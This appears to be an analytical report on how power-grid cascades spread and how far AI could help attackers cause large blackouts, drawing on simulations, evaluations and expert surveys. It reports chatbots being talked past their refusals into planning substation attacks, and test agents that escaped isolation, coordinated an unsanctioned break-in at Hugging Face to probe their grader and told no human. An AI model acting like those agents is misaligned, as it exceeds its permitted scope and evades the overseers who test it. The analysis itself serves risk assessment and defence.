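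Researchers disagreed about this at the time. A 2009 paper by Wang and Rong had argued that attacks on lightly loaded nodes could cause disproportionately large failures, and it had attracted attention from the American government and press. In the power-flow model, such attacks did less damage than random ones. *The Power Grid as a Complex Network* (2011), a survey, describes a simpler model in which attacking lightly loaded nodes could do more or less damage than attacking heavily loaded ones, depending on how much load the researchers initially put on the network. That finding may reflect the model's assumptions more than the behaviour of real grids.

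### A small set of vulnerable lines

In *Small vulnerable sets determine large network cascades in power grids*, Yang, Nishikawa and Motter (2017) simulated the three grids that serve the United States and southern Canada, using 46 snapshots of their condition between 2008 and 2013. In each run they removed three random lines, recalculated the flows, and let other lines fail as they overheated. They counted these "primary" failures separately from "secondary" ones, in which an intact line loses power because other failures have cut it off.

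Only 10.8% of links in the network ever had a primary failure. The most vulnerable fifth of those, or about 2% of all links, accounted for around 85% of primary failures. Under any one set of conditions, even fewer links were vulnerable, averaging 48 out of 7,637 in the Texas grid.

These lines fail during a cascade, but losing them would not necessarily start one. The initial failures were random, so the study did not measure whether targeting gives an attacker an advantage. The 2% of links also accounted for less than 85% of all the damage, because secondary failures were nearly four times as common as primary ones and were spread more evenly.

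The study does suggest that location matters, since cascades that cut off at least 300 MW tended to begin closer to vulnerable lines than smaller cascades did. But 300 MW is about 1% of the demand lost in the Iberian blackout, so a cascade counted as large in this comparison could still be a local event.

Timing mattered a great deal. The average size of a cascade varied by a factor of 10 to 100 between operating conditions, far more than the factor of 3.6 from choosing the busiest nodes, though the two figures come from different models and are only roughly comparable. The vulnerable lines also changed with the season and the level of demand. The sets of vulnerable lines overlapped more than they would by chance, but few lines were vulnerable in every snapshot, so an attacker's old list of weak points would be only partly correct.

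Lines also tend to fail in groups. *Vulnerability and co-susceptibility determine the size of network cascades* (2017), a companion paper on the Texas grid, found that the variance in cascade size was between 1.2 and about 40 times what it would be if lines failed independently. Very large cascades are therefore more common than the vulnerability of individual lines would suggest.

### How precise the choice has to be

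Moussawi and colleagues simulated a version of the European grid with enough spare capacity to survive the loss of any single station. Removing nine random stations started a cascade in fewer than 20% of runs, compared with about 50% when all nine were in one small area.

The results were hard to predict from the stations' characteristics. In one set of runs, either no cascade followed or only 30% to 60% of the network stayed connected, and few runs fell in between. Neither the number of links nor the load on the nine stations predicted the outcome. In one example, replacing some of the nine with others nearby spread a local failure across much of the continent. Some larger strikes did less damage than smaller ones. An attacker with roughly the right information might therefore fail to start a cascade.

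This was a simplified model of the 2002 grid, and it measured damage by loss of connection rather than loss of supply. Like the other two power studies, it used equations that leave out voltage and the motion of generators. *Cascading Failures in Power Grids* (2022) found that this simplification undercounts failures after a targeted attack and misses cases where the grid collapses because generators fall out of step. None of these models could have reproduced the Iberian cascade, which spread through rising voltage.

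### What attacker–defender optimisation computes

There are about 10³⁷ ways to choose nine substations out of 55,000, far too many to simulate one by one. Attacker–defender optimisation searches for the worst combination mathematically. Salmerón, Wood and Baldick published an influential version for power grids in 2004. In its basic form, the attacker picks a fixed number of targets, and the operator then reroutes power to keep as many customers supplied as possible:

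worst-case damage = max over strikes [ min over operator responses (unmet demand) ]

Suppose three lines with capacities of 60, 50 and 30 MW supply a city that needs 100 MW. Losing the 60 MW line leaves 80 MW of capacity, so 20 MW of demand goes unmet. Losing the 50 MW line leaves 10 MW unmet, and losing the 30 MW line leaves none. The average is 10 MW, so an attacker who cuts the largest line causes twice the shortfall expected from cutting one at random. If the attacker can cut two lines, the worst pair leaves 70 MW unmet and the average pair about 53 MW, so the ratio falls to about 1.3.

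In many versions, the defender first decides what to protect. If the city makes its largest line invulnerable, the worst single strike leaves only 10 MW of demand unmet. Utilities can use the same calculation on a real grid to decide where walls, guards or spare equipment would help most.

The calculation usually assumes the attacker knows nearly everything about the grid: its layout, the electrical properties and capacity of every line, demand at the time, and how operators will respond. It also assumes every strike succeeds. *Cost Restrained Hybrid Attacks in Power Grids* (2020) notes that models normally take the layout and electrical data as given. *Grid Trouble in Paradise* (2026), which examines grid equipment exposed to the Internet, leaves imperfect knowledge of the grid and errors in coordination to future work.

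Such complete knowledge is hard to get. Hines and Yang both needed restricted federal data for their studies, and Yang's team had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. A state that has spied on a grid for years, as Russia did in Ukraine, might come close to having it, but a small group probably would not.

A defender has good reason to assume a well-informed attacker, because a plan that can handle the worst strike can also handle lesser ones. The result is still not a forecast of the damage an attacker would do. It also isn't a firm upper limit on that damage, because the basic version assumes the operator responds perfectly and leaves out any cascade that develops before the operator can act.

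### The claim about nine substations

In March 2014, The Wall Street Journal reported on an internal analysis by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the American electricity regulator. WGBH's *Small-Scale Attacks Could Bring Down U.S. Power Grid, Report Says* (2014) summarised the claim that saboteurs could black out the whole country for months by disabling as few as nine of its 55,000 substations.

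People repeating the claim have tended to leave out its conditions. Fox News' *US could suffer nationwide blackout due to sabotage* mentions that the attack would have to come on a hot summer day. The mainland United States also has three separate grids, so the nine strikes would have to be divided among all three. FERC's *Second Set of Responses of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*, written for a Senate committee, quotes the newspaper's further claim that different sets of nine produced similar results.

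Department of Energy (DOE) officials made the main criticism when they reviewed the analysis in 2014 to decide whether to classify it. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of Controls for Protecting Nonpublic Information* (2015) quotes their conclusions. The analysis assumed that the targeted power stations were running at their peak, that every safety system failed, and that nobody could restore the substations. Even then, the officials wrote, the grids would break into islands of power, "not total loss of power". The Inspector General concluded that FERC's staff had in effect discredited their own results by describing the scenarios as hypothetical.

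That criticism is substantial but not decisive. The officials were ruling on secrecy and relied partly on what FERC's staff told them, and the Inspector General does not report that anyone reran the simulation. Officials also wanted to share the analysis with utilities, which gave them a reason to keep it unclassified. FERC left its method out of the public answers to the Senate, so outsiders cannot check it. Its acting chair, Cheryl LaFleur, called the article irresponsible in a statement reported by Courthouse News, but her complaint there was about publishing sensitive information, not the accuracy of the result.

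The claim also combines two predictions that need different evidence. A power-flow simulation can estimate whether the grids would collapse, but not whether they would stay down for months, because that depends on spare transformers, repair crews and how much of the grid could run without the lost substations. The public evidence does not support a total national blackout lasting months, though it leaves open whether losing nine well-chosen substations when the grid was already under severe strain could cause blackouts across much of the country.

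### Why assessments of attacks disagree

Experts differ widely on which attacks on the grid are realistic. For *Shedding Light on Inconsistencies in Grid Cybersecurity* (2023), Singer, Pandey and colleagues surveyed 18 experts about four well-studied threats and found disagreement about all four. They then varied the assumptions in simulations of each threat to see how much the results changed.

An attacker could hijack large numbers of Internet-connected air conditioners, water heaters and other appliances, then switch them on together. According to Carnegie Mellon University, the original study suggested that a sudden 2% rise in demand could cause a blackout, while later work found no effect at 1% and very little at 10%. Much of the difference comes from the protections that each study includes. *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (Huang, Cardenas and Baldick, 2019) examines these protections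 in detail.

Singer and colleagues identified five sources of inconsistency, and each had a significant effect on the results:

- unrealistic grid layouts, including some too fragile to meet normal reliability standards
- attackers with implausible powers, such as control of every sensor in a region
- too few operating conditions, usually with no emergencies
- simulators that omit important processes, such as reserves and automatic load shedding
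- simulators that include those processes but get them wrong, for example by making generators respond at an unrealistic speed

Correcting the errors made some threats look smaller and others larger. The appliance attack needed many more devices and became much less feasible on realistic grids. But attackers who took control of circuit breakers in substations could do much more during an emergency, and might need significantly fewer substations than earlier models suggested. Adding a protection can also change the result in either direction. Load shedding normally limits a blackout, but in Spain it made the rising voltage worse.

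More recent work still has some of these problems. *The Dark Side of Flexibility* (2025) represents Sweden's national grid with a nine-node test network. The network responded to a disturbance much as the Swedish grid had in a real incident, which supports the paper's results on frequency, but it is too small to reveal much about which substations matter or how far failures would spread. *Grid Trouble in Paradise* also leaves protection systems and rapid changes in frequency for later study.

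The advantage of 3.6 is therefore best read as a result for one model under one set of conditions. The direction of the effect is more reliable than its size, because in all the power-flow results above, targeting the busiest nodes or concentrating the strike did more harm than striking at random.

### Three effects of better targeting

Better targeting can make a large cascade more likely, make it larger within one coupled system, or let an attacker strike several systems at once. The table uses invented figures to separate these effects. It starts with a random strike on a grid that serves 50 million people. The strike has a 2% chance of cutting off power to 10 million of them and otherwise does nothing.

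| Strike | Chance of a large cascade | People cut off if it happens | Average loss | Largest loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random, on one grid | 2% | 10 million | 200,000 | 10 million |
| Higher chance | 20% | 10 million | 2 million | 10 million |
| Larger cascade | 2% | 30 million | 600,000 | 30 million |
| Random, on three such grids at once | 2% on each | 10 million on each | 600,000 | 30 million |

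In these simulations, attacks on chosen targets raise the average loss mainly by making a large cascade more likely, as extra initial failures do in the branching model. The largest loss does not change. The concentrated strikes simulated by Moussawi and colleagues are the clearest example.

The evidence that targeting makes cascades larger is harder to interpret. Hines and colleagues report an average blackout of 20% after random strikes, but the average alone doesn't show whether every strike blacked out a fifth of the area or 28% of strikes blacked out 72% of it and the rest did nothing. In the second case, targeting the busiest nodes would have made large blackouts more common but no larger. In some other systems, such as the Hungarian supply-chain model and the simulated attacks on American payments, the choice of target clearly increases the damage.

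A larger cascade does more damage, but it cannot spread beyond the coupled system. An attack on several grids can exceed the maximum damage possible on any one of them, because the maximums add together. Any claim about the whole United States therefore has to involve all three of its grids.

An attacker is less likely to collapse several grids than one. If strikes on three grids each have a 50% chance of causing a collapse and the outcomes are independent, the chance that all three collapse is 12.5%. With five grids, it is about 3%. A software flaw shared by all the grids could make the outcomes much less independent, and neighbouring grids that failed together could not help one another restart.

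Simultaneous strikes also require more knowledge. Each grid has different vulnerable parts, which change with electricity demand, so an attacker would need current data on each grid, whether from spies, insiders or AI. A time that suits an attack on one grid may not suit an attack on another. Demand in much of Europe is low in May, when India is at its hottest, and a summer evening peak in New York comes in the middle of the night in Delhi.

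## Tests, incident reports and expert estimates of what AI adds

To bring down several grids at once, an attacker would need current data on each grid, access to dozens of sites, and enough skilled people to attack those sites simultaneously. In 2017 the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, judged that an attack on the American grid alone would take months of planning, significant resources and a team with broad expertise. AI could reduce all these requirements. Evidence on how far it has done so comes from simulated attacks, official warnings and experts' estimates.

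### How big the attack would have to be

The most direct study is *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. The study estimates that an AI-enabled cyberattack on the American grid would have to black out around 100 million people for roughly a week to cause $100 billion in damage.

That is 700 million person-days of outage, at about $143 each. As a rough check, the US-Canadian task force on the 2003 blackout cited American losses of $4 billion to $10 billion. That is $80 to $200 for each of about 50 million person-days, or roughly $140 to $360 in today's prices. At those rates, $100 billion of damage would take between 280 million and 700 million person-days, so GovAI's estimate is plausible but at the high end. A week-long outage might also cost more per day than a short one, because firms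 would run out of stocks and backup fuel.

GovAI describes this as four orders of magnitude more disruption than any recorded grid cyberattack. In person-days, it is about 5,000 times the 2015 attack in Ukraine.

| Event | Person-days of outage | Multiple of the 2015 attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyberattack on Ukraine, 2015 | 140,000 | 1 |
| Iberian blackout, 2025 | 23 million | 160 |
| North American blackout, 2003 | 50 million | 360 |
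| Attack causing $10 billion in damage, at $143 per person-day | 70 million | 500 |
| Attack causing $100 billion in damage | 700 million | 5,000 |
| Missile campaign against Ukraine, late 2022 | 1 billion | 7,000 |

The ceiling on a single grid does not rule out the $100 billion attack, because the grid covering eastern North America serves more than 200 million people. Keeping the power off long enough would be harder, since none of the accidental cascades described earlier left the average customer without power for as long as two days. To make an outage last a week, an attacker would have to destroy equipment that takes a long time to replace, or start a cascade and then keep operators from restoring power.

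GovAI analysed both routes and found no single narrow technical bottleneck. For example, an AI model that could write attack code for an unfamiliar protection device would solve only one of many problems. According to GovAI, the main constraint seems to be organisational, because an attacker would have to combine many skills and use them against dozens or hundreds of sites.

This affects which attackers could benefit from AI. The most capable states may already be able to carry out such an attack, but GovAI thinks fear of retaliation or escalation largely restrains them outside active conflict. Terrorist groups may have less to fear from retaliation, as *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) points out, but they lack the capacity. GovAI thinks an AI system that gave them this capacity would probably pose more serious risks in other domains, so it considers the $100 billion scenario a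 poor trigger for costly safeguards aimed specifically at grid attacks.

GovAI regards attacks causing $10 billion in damage as qualitatively easier and possibly a more useful warning threshold. Judging by the table, one reason may be that an attack of that size would need only slightly more disruption than the 2003 blackout. One very large cascade could therefore nearly cause that much damage, even if operators restored power at the usual speed. Such an attack would still be hundreds of times larger than any cyberattack on a grid so far.

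### Choosing targets

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested whether four popular chatbots would help plan terrorist attacks. *Федерални агенти на САЩ са получили помощ от водещите AI чатботове*, a Bulgarian news report from November 2026, describes the results. All four refused at first, but investigators posing as ordinary users got around the refusals. Two then helped plan a bombing, and the other two planned physical attacks on electrical substations. Each plan took less than 12 hours, and the chatbots gave details such as specific targets and times.

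The test is good evidence that a persistent user can defeat the safeguards on public chatbots. It is much weaker evidence about the grid, because a plan can name a substation that matters little. In the power-flow simulations, the damage depended on the load on each part of the grid, and the most vulnerable lines changed with the season. Researchers needed restricted data to find those lines. A chatbot without the data cannot identify them, and anyone with the data can use optimisation methods published two decades ago.

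AI might be more useful to hackers who have already stolen a lot of information. Adevărul's *„Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești”*, a Romanian summary of a Financial Times analysis, quotes Robert Lee, head of the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos. Lee expects that groups such as those behind the Ukrainian blackouts could feed what they have learned over the years into an AI model and prepare larger attacks. AI can also help attackers read equipment manuals, which used to take specialised training.

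AI probably gives the least informed attackers the most help in choosing targets. It could steer them towards busy substations, whose loss did the most damage in simulations. There is little public evidence that AI can find the rare combinations of targets that would collapse a whole grid. A state that has spied on that grid for years may not need the help.

### Reaching them

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures how far AI models can get through simulated attacks without human help. One simulated attack, on a corporate network, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 14 hours. In results published in March 2026, a leading model from August 2024 completed an average of 1.7 steps, and one from February 2026 completed 9.8 with the same computing budget. Increasing that budget tenfold improved progress by up to 59%, so an attacker can make up for some lack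 of skill by spending more on computing.

AISI's other simulation is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In the March results, the best models completed fewer than two steps on average. In April, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, finished the corporate attack in three of ten attempts but could not finish the industrial one. In May, it reported that a newer version of the model had finished the industrial attack in three of ten attempts.

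These simulated networks are easier to attack than a well-defended company. They contain deliberate weaknesses, nobody is watching for intruders, and a model is not penalized for setting off an alarm. AISI said it could not tell from the April results whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. A simulated control system also leaves out much of what makes real plants hard to attack, such as old equipment from several manufacturers and operators who can switch to manual control.

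The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit that works to reduce risks from AI, summarises a Reuters report about a student in Texas who caught an AI agent trying to upload malicious code to a real software project. AISI was testing the agent, and the student thought it was a person.

Tests can also measure how much an AI model reduces the resources an attacker needs. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) proposes scoring models by this reduction across a whole attack, from research on the victim to the final damage. A model that did well on a difficult hacking puzzle would still get a low score if it saved attackers only a little on a step that already took few resources.

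Outside the laboratory, attackers have begun to use AI against industrial equipment. On 19 August 2026, the NSA (2026) and other American agencies warned of AI-generated scripts aimed at programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run pumps, valves and other machinery. The targets included energy, water, chemical and food production. The agencies described the activity as reconnaissance and capability development, and the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI at George Mason University notes that most of it was preparation and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks. The warning gives no evidence that AI has made attacks on such equipment more destructive.

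In November, the FBI warned that attackers were using an AI tool to automate several stages of an intrusion. According to the Bulgarian report, attackers could gain privileged access within three hours of starting an attack. They had used AI this way against organisations in many industries, including energy.

Cyber extortion is growing fast, but only slightly faster in 2026 than in earlier years. The security company Orange Cyberdefense counted about 1,500 cases in 2020, 7,100 in 2025 and 7,500 in the first nine months of 2026, according to Adevărul. Cases grew by an average of 36% a year up to 2025, and will grow by about 41% in 2026 if the current pace holds. None of the cases the company analysed was a fully automated attack run by AI. Extortion differs from sabotage, so these figures are only an indirect guide to attacks on infrastructure.

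AI has made poorly protected systems easier to reach, and the evidence for this is stronger than the evidence that it helps with any other part of an attack on infrastructure. There is less evidence that AI has made well-defended power companies easier to reach. In *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks*, McDonnell (2026) quotes a senior American energy official who said in March that the expanding grid gave adversaries more places to attack. As of that month, the United States had still avoided a large-scale breach of its grid.

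### Striking many at once

A simple probability calculation shows why coordination matters. Suppose an attack on a grid works only if at least 40 of 50 chosen sites fail at the same time, and each site fails or survives independently of the others.

| Chance of success at each site | Chance that at least 40 of 50 fail |
| --- | --- |
| 60% | 0.2% |
| 70% | 8% |
| 80% | 58% |
| 90% | 99% |

An AI tool that raised the success rate at each site from 60% to 80% could turn a plan that would almost certainly fail into one that succeeds more often than not. An attacker could also make up for a low success rate by hitting more sites. With a 60% chance at each of 80 sites, at least 40 sites would fail about 97% of the time. Hitting more sites helps only if the sites are interchangeable, and the simulations of targeted strikes suggest that substations often are not.

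The attacker also has to stay hidden until every site is ready. If defenders have a 2% chance each month of finding the intrusion at any given site, an attacker who needs six months at each of 50 sites has a 0.2% chance of staying hidden at all of them, compared with 36% for an attacker who needs one month. Speed may therefore matter more than skill in an attack on many targets, and AI clearly makes attackers faster. A single discovery would not always expose the rest of the operation, but it could lead defenders to search other sites for the same traces.

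In July 2026, about 700 AI agents took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without human direction. They were among about 1,200 agents that OpenAI was testing. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they had found a way to exchange messages. They divided the attack into eight workstreams, and one agent assigned tasks to others to avoid duplicate work. Some agents got in each other's way, and none alerted a human. The Center for AI Safety summarises two investigations of the attack, one by OpenAI and one by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research.

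This weakens GovAI's constraint, because it shows that a few hundred agents can divide up a complicated intrusion without hundreds of people to manage them. But they attacked one online company to get information, and could retry until something worked. To attack a grid, they would have to prepare dozens of different sites quietly and disable them at the same time, often with only one chance at each. The agents also had similar abilities, whereas GovAI is concerned with combining diverse ones, possibly including knowledge that exists only inside a particular power company. If every agent misunderstood the same piece of equipment, they would all fail.

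An attacker can, however, damage many small utilities without coordinating the attacks. The Center for AI Safety reports that cyberattacks hit more than 100 American water facilities in July 2026, 30 of them in Minnesota. It also describes an argument by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, that such facilities used to be hardly worth a skilled hacker's time because each serves so few people, but that attackers can now use AI to automate much of the work and target many facilities in parallel.

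*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) describes the same incentive with an economic model. An attack is worthwhile when

probability of success × value of the target > cost of the attack

If disrupting a small water utility is worth $50,000 to an attacker and the chance of success is 20%, the attack makes sense only if it costs less than $10,000. A tool that cuts the cost from $30,000 to $3,000 makes every similar utility worth attacking. The total damage could be large, but it would be the sum of many local outages, because a region served by a hundred separate water systems does not lose all its water when one of them fails.

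The same reasoning can favour defenders of the grid. Johns Hopkins APL (2025), an American research laboratory, argues that spreading generation and batteries across many small sites means an adversary has to disrupt far more targets. This protects the grid less if a few companies control thousands of those sites with the same software, because one flaw could then affect them all. APL notes that such companies, many of them start-ups, already use AI to manage power from small sites.

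AI has made it easier to attack many weakly defended places separately. No one has tested whether it can coordinate a simultaneous attack on a defended grid, and a demonstration that it can would be a good reason to revise GovAI's conclusion.

### What experts estimate

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to put numbers on AI's contribution. The lead organisation, SaferAI, is a non-profit that works on managing AI risk. The team built nine models of different kinds of cyberattack, two of which concern sabotage of infrastructure. All nine divide the risk into four factors:

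expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

Ten groups that each make two attempts a year, succeed 5% of the time and cause $50 million in damage per success would do an average of $50 million of damage a year. If AI increased each of these four factors by half, the total would rise about fivefold, because 1.5⁴ ≈ 5. Murray and colleagues found that all four factors contributed to the increase in risk, in proportions that varied by type of attack.

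To get their estimates, they broke each attack into steps and estimated the risk without AI, using past cases and reports on what attackers do. Experts then estimated how the factors behind that risk would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty. A computer simulation combined their estimates thousands of times, drawing different values from each expert's range, to produce a spread of possible damage.

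In seven of the nine models, the AI available at the time increased the expected damage, and an AI that could reliably solve every benchmark task increased it considerably more. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. The model of infrastructure disruption includes "target uplift", meaning that AI lets attackers go after larger or better-defended victims. The attackers in that model are at the fourth of five capability levels, counting up from amateurs, so its results are little evidence about small groups with no experience.

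The numbers are very uncertain. Nine cybersecurity specialists gave estimates for only one of the nine models. For the others, Murray and colleagues used language models to simulate experts, and one person checked the answers for implausible values. At least one of the two infrastructure models therefore depends on simulated experts. Compared with the human experts, the language models often predicted smaller increases in the number of attacks and the damage, and their estimates were more confident. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures.

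The benchmarks are also dated. Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench tests whether AI can find, exploit and fix known flaws in real software. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had solved every Cybench task it tried, a level of ability that Murray and colleagues had treated as still in the future. But neither benchmark tests the coordination that GovAI considers the main obstacle, so a perfect score is weak evidence that an AI model could help black out a country.

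*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports more alarming estimates from a broader survey, though its question was less specific. The survey asked 272 AI experts in late 2025 about the next five years. On average, they put the chance of catastrophic harm from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks above 10%, even with practical safeguards in place.

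This category includes biological and other weapons, so the figure is not an estimate of the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or severe harm that is hard to measure, such as the collapse of democracy. Someone could expect cyberattacks to cause $100 billion of damage without expecting mass deaths or a long blackout. Saeri and colleagues describe the results as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies.

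Some specialists are much more sceptical. In *Lights Out*, Johansmeyer (2025) uses hurricanes to examine what a large blackout caused by a cyberattack might do to society, and considers such an attack extremely difficult to carry out.

### The argument over autonomous cyber agents

Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that a state could lose control of an AI system it built to attack infrastructure. They write that AI tools can already carry out almost every stage of a cyberattack with little or no human help. The tools are weakest at the last stage, when the system has access to a network and must decide by itself what to do with it.

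They expect states to build such systems anyway. Being able to cut off a rival's electricity or water gives a state leverage, and small countries without nuclear weapons might want a system that retaliates automatically if an enemy disables their government. Competition could push them to deploy it before testing it properly.

An armed drone that escapes human control eventually runs out of fuel or ammunition, but escaped software could keep operating by copying itself onto many computers, running different parts in different places and replacing any part that defenders removed. Dubber and Lazar admit that a model spread across unreliable networks would be slow, but regard the slowness as an engineering problem that states could solve within a few years.

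They also respond to the objection that AI agents are too brittle to work unsupervised. Computers communicate through precise rules, so a network is easier for an agent to interpret than a battlefield is for a robot. The WannaCry and NotPetya worms of 2017 could not adapt, yet they caused more than $14 billion in damage. They dispute the claim that a large AI model could not copy itself unnoticed, because thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from major companies before anyone detected them. They doubt that a ban would help, because countries could hide their work and leaked code spreads easily.

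Since they wrote, the July attack on Hugging Face has strengthened the weakest part of their case. The agents had been assigned test tasks, and they decided to break into another company to learn about the system that graded them. But that incident and the worms mostly involve ordinary computers. The Ukrainian attacks showed that a hacker who controls a power company's computers can still misunderstand how the equipment connected to them will respond.

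Dubber and Lazar make a better case that a rogue agent would be hard to remove than that it would do catastrophic damage. The two worms' $14 billion in damage equals about an hour of world output. To cause mass deaths, the agent would have to interrupt essential services in many places for a long time, and they do not work out how it would do that. Their definition of catastrophe also starts at the scale of the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed about 230,000 people, far fewer than the tenth of humanity in a common definition of global catastrophe.

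However, an agent that copied itself could avoid one limit on cascades, because it could reach power companies on several continents without any failure passing between their grids. The damage at each company would be direct, perhaps followed by a local cascade.

Robert Lee thinks talk of fully autonomous AI distracts from attacks that are already happening. According to Adevărul, he is confident that cyberattacks on industrial systems will kill people as criminals and other groups gain abilities that used to belong to intelligence services. Lee has a commercial interest in the subject, because his company sells protection against such attacks. But in 2017, attackers interfered with the safety systems of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia without needing autonomous AI, and they might have caused a major accident if their software had not unexpectedly shut the plant down.

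Marcus Hutchins, who helped stop WannaCry, points out that most attackers will not spend money on sophisticated methods when they can get in with a deceptive email. The view of Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, is closer to that of Dubber and Lazar. His worst reasonable scenario is a more powerful, AI-enabled version of WannaCry or NotPetya that accidentally gets out of control, so that hospitals turn away ambulances and shops cannot take payments.

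Most of these people would recommend similar protections. Dubber and Lazar want utilities to separate their networks and keep manual controls, which would also help against human attackers. The disagreement matters more for governments that must choose between securing today's weakly protected plants and funding research on how to detect and disable a self-copying agent. On present evidence, securing the plants should come first, because it would help whichever forecast is right.

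### AI in defence and the speed of patching

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of major technology companies access to Mythos Preview for this purpose. POWER's *Project Glasswing*, an article for the electricity industry, reports that the model found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including a 27-year-old one in software used in firewalls and critical infrastructure. The count comes from Anthropic. Finding a flaw does not make a power station safer until someone has written, tested and installed a fix.

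Power companies are often slow at that last step because many control systems run continuously, and a bad update could itself cause an outage, as the rushed fixes of November 2026 suggest. The time for which they are exposed is roughly

exposed time = time to install a fix − time for attackers to exploit the flaw

Suppose AI cuts the time attackers need to exploit a flaw from 30 days to one. An online service that installs fixes within three days used to be safe and is now exposed for up to two days. A utility that takes 180 days was already exposed for 150 and is now exposed for 179. Faster exploitation therefore makes a bigger difference to organisations that install fixes quickly. The utility is affected more by AI finding more flaws and letting more people exploit them.

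Installing fixes faster would help, and so would reducing the need for them. The American agencies that issued the August warning advised operators to disconnect controllers from the internet wherever possible and restrict who can use them. A controller's flaws are hard to exploit if an attacker cannot reach it, even if AI finds them quickly.

AI may help defenders more in noticing intrusions. POWER reports a claim by Amazon Web Services that AI had cut the average time its engineers spend analysing computer logs from six hours to seven minutes. In the earlier example, an attacker who needed one month at 50 sites had a 36% chance of staying hidden. If better monitoring raised the monthly chance of discovery at each site from 2% to 10%, the attacker's chance of staying hidden would fall to about 0.5%. Better detection could therefore cancel much of what attackers gain from speed, if someone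 investigates the warnings. A water utility with a handful of staff may lack both the monitoring tools and the time to investigate.

*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* argues that AI will strengthen defence more slowly than attack, because an attacker needs only one weakness while a defender must protect everything and keep the service running. That seems right for older industrial equipment, but less obviously so for large technology companies, which can search their own code with the best models and send a fix to every customer. In August 2026, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, as Pacifici (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*. Many signatories sell AI or security products, but the attacks on small water utilities suggest that the warning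 came late for some organisations.

The American government has begun a six-month trial in Texas to find and fix weaknesses at water facilities, helping small utilities with work they cannot manage alone. The Center for AI Safety says officials hope to extend the trial to the rest of the country. Its effect on the number of successful attacks will be better evidence about defence in the AI era than the number of flaws that any model finds.

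### Hindering repair

AI cyber tests usually end when the model has completed its attack, so they show very little about how long the damage would last. Attackers might use AI to damage more transformers or to interfere with a restart, although AI cannot lengthen the wait for a new transformer. A restart can tolerate little interference. In the Iberian blackout, several black starts failed and telephone systems stopped working even though no attacker was interfering.

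An AI agent that remained hidden in a power company's computers could attack again as operators restored service. Even if operators only suspected it was there, they might have to check or rebuild their systems first. The persistence that worries Dubber and Lazar could matter most during this recovery. Manual operation limits the danger, because an agent cannot stop a trained engineer from closing a switch by hand unless it has damaged the equipment. A company that had automated its substations and lost those manual skills would be much worse off.

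Operators can use AI too. *AI for the Grid*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes tools that forecast demand, help keep a grid stable and speed up restoration. Better forecasts would make it safer to reconnect customers in small steps, but operators could not trust those tools if they ran on computers the attackers had reached. A national emergency would also require many companies and agencies to agree on what to repair first. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* expresses doubt that the American government is ready, citing its poor coordination during smaller incidents.

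Evidence that AI can prolong an outage is therefore much weaker than evidence that it can help attackers break in. This matters because the $100 billion scenario depends on keeping 100 million people without power for a week. An attacker who could start a huge cascade but not slow the repairs would more likely cause a blackout like the one in 2003.

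## Scenario studies of cascades reaching global harm

No attack on infrastructure has come close to causing a global catastrophe, so studies of such a catastrophe have to start from an invented event. Insurers use these scenarios to estimate how large their claims could be, and catastrophic-risk researchers use them to examine whether people could still get food. Scenario writers usually choose how long the outage lasts and whether help can arrive, and the results depend heavily on both.

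### A blackout of 93 million people

*Business Blackout* (2015), a scenario developed by Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, with researchers at the University of Cambridge, describes a cyberattack that leaves 93 million people without power across 15 American states and Washington DC. The attackers damage 50 large generators, about 7% of those in the region, and the failure then cascades much as it did in the 2003 blackout. Most other generators are intact, but companies are slow to reconnect them because they don't yet know what damaged the 50.

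Lloyd's published three versions. The person-days below multiply its average time without power by 93 million.

| Version | Generators damaged | Average time without power | Person-days | Direct loss to customers | Loss of American GDP over five years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mildest | 50 | 3.8 days | 350 million | $61 billion | $243 billion |
| Middle | 50 | 8.1 days | 750 million | $130 billion | $544 billion |
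| Extreme | 100 | 13.8 days | 1.3 billion | $223 billion | $1,024 billion |

The direct loss is an estimate of what the missing electricity was worth to each part of the economy. It comes to about $173 per person-day, close to the $143 implied by GovAI's $100 billion threshold. The total loss is four to five times larger because it also includes a slump that continues after the power returns.

To calculate that slump, the Cambridge researchers assumed that consumption and labour productivity fall by half wherever the power is off. In the mildest version, 29.5% of Americans are without power for 3.78 days of a three-month quarter, so the national fall is

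29.5% × (3.78 ÷ 91) × 50% ≈ 0.6%

The scenario also assumes that exports from the area stop completely and that market confidence falls by 5%, 10% or 20%, depending on the version. A standard model of the economy then converts these shocks into lost GDP. The falls in consumption are based on the length of the outage, but the round figures for confidence are a judgement. In all three versions, the economy returns to its earlier path before the end of the third year.

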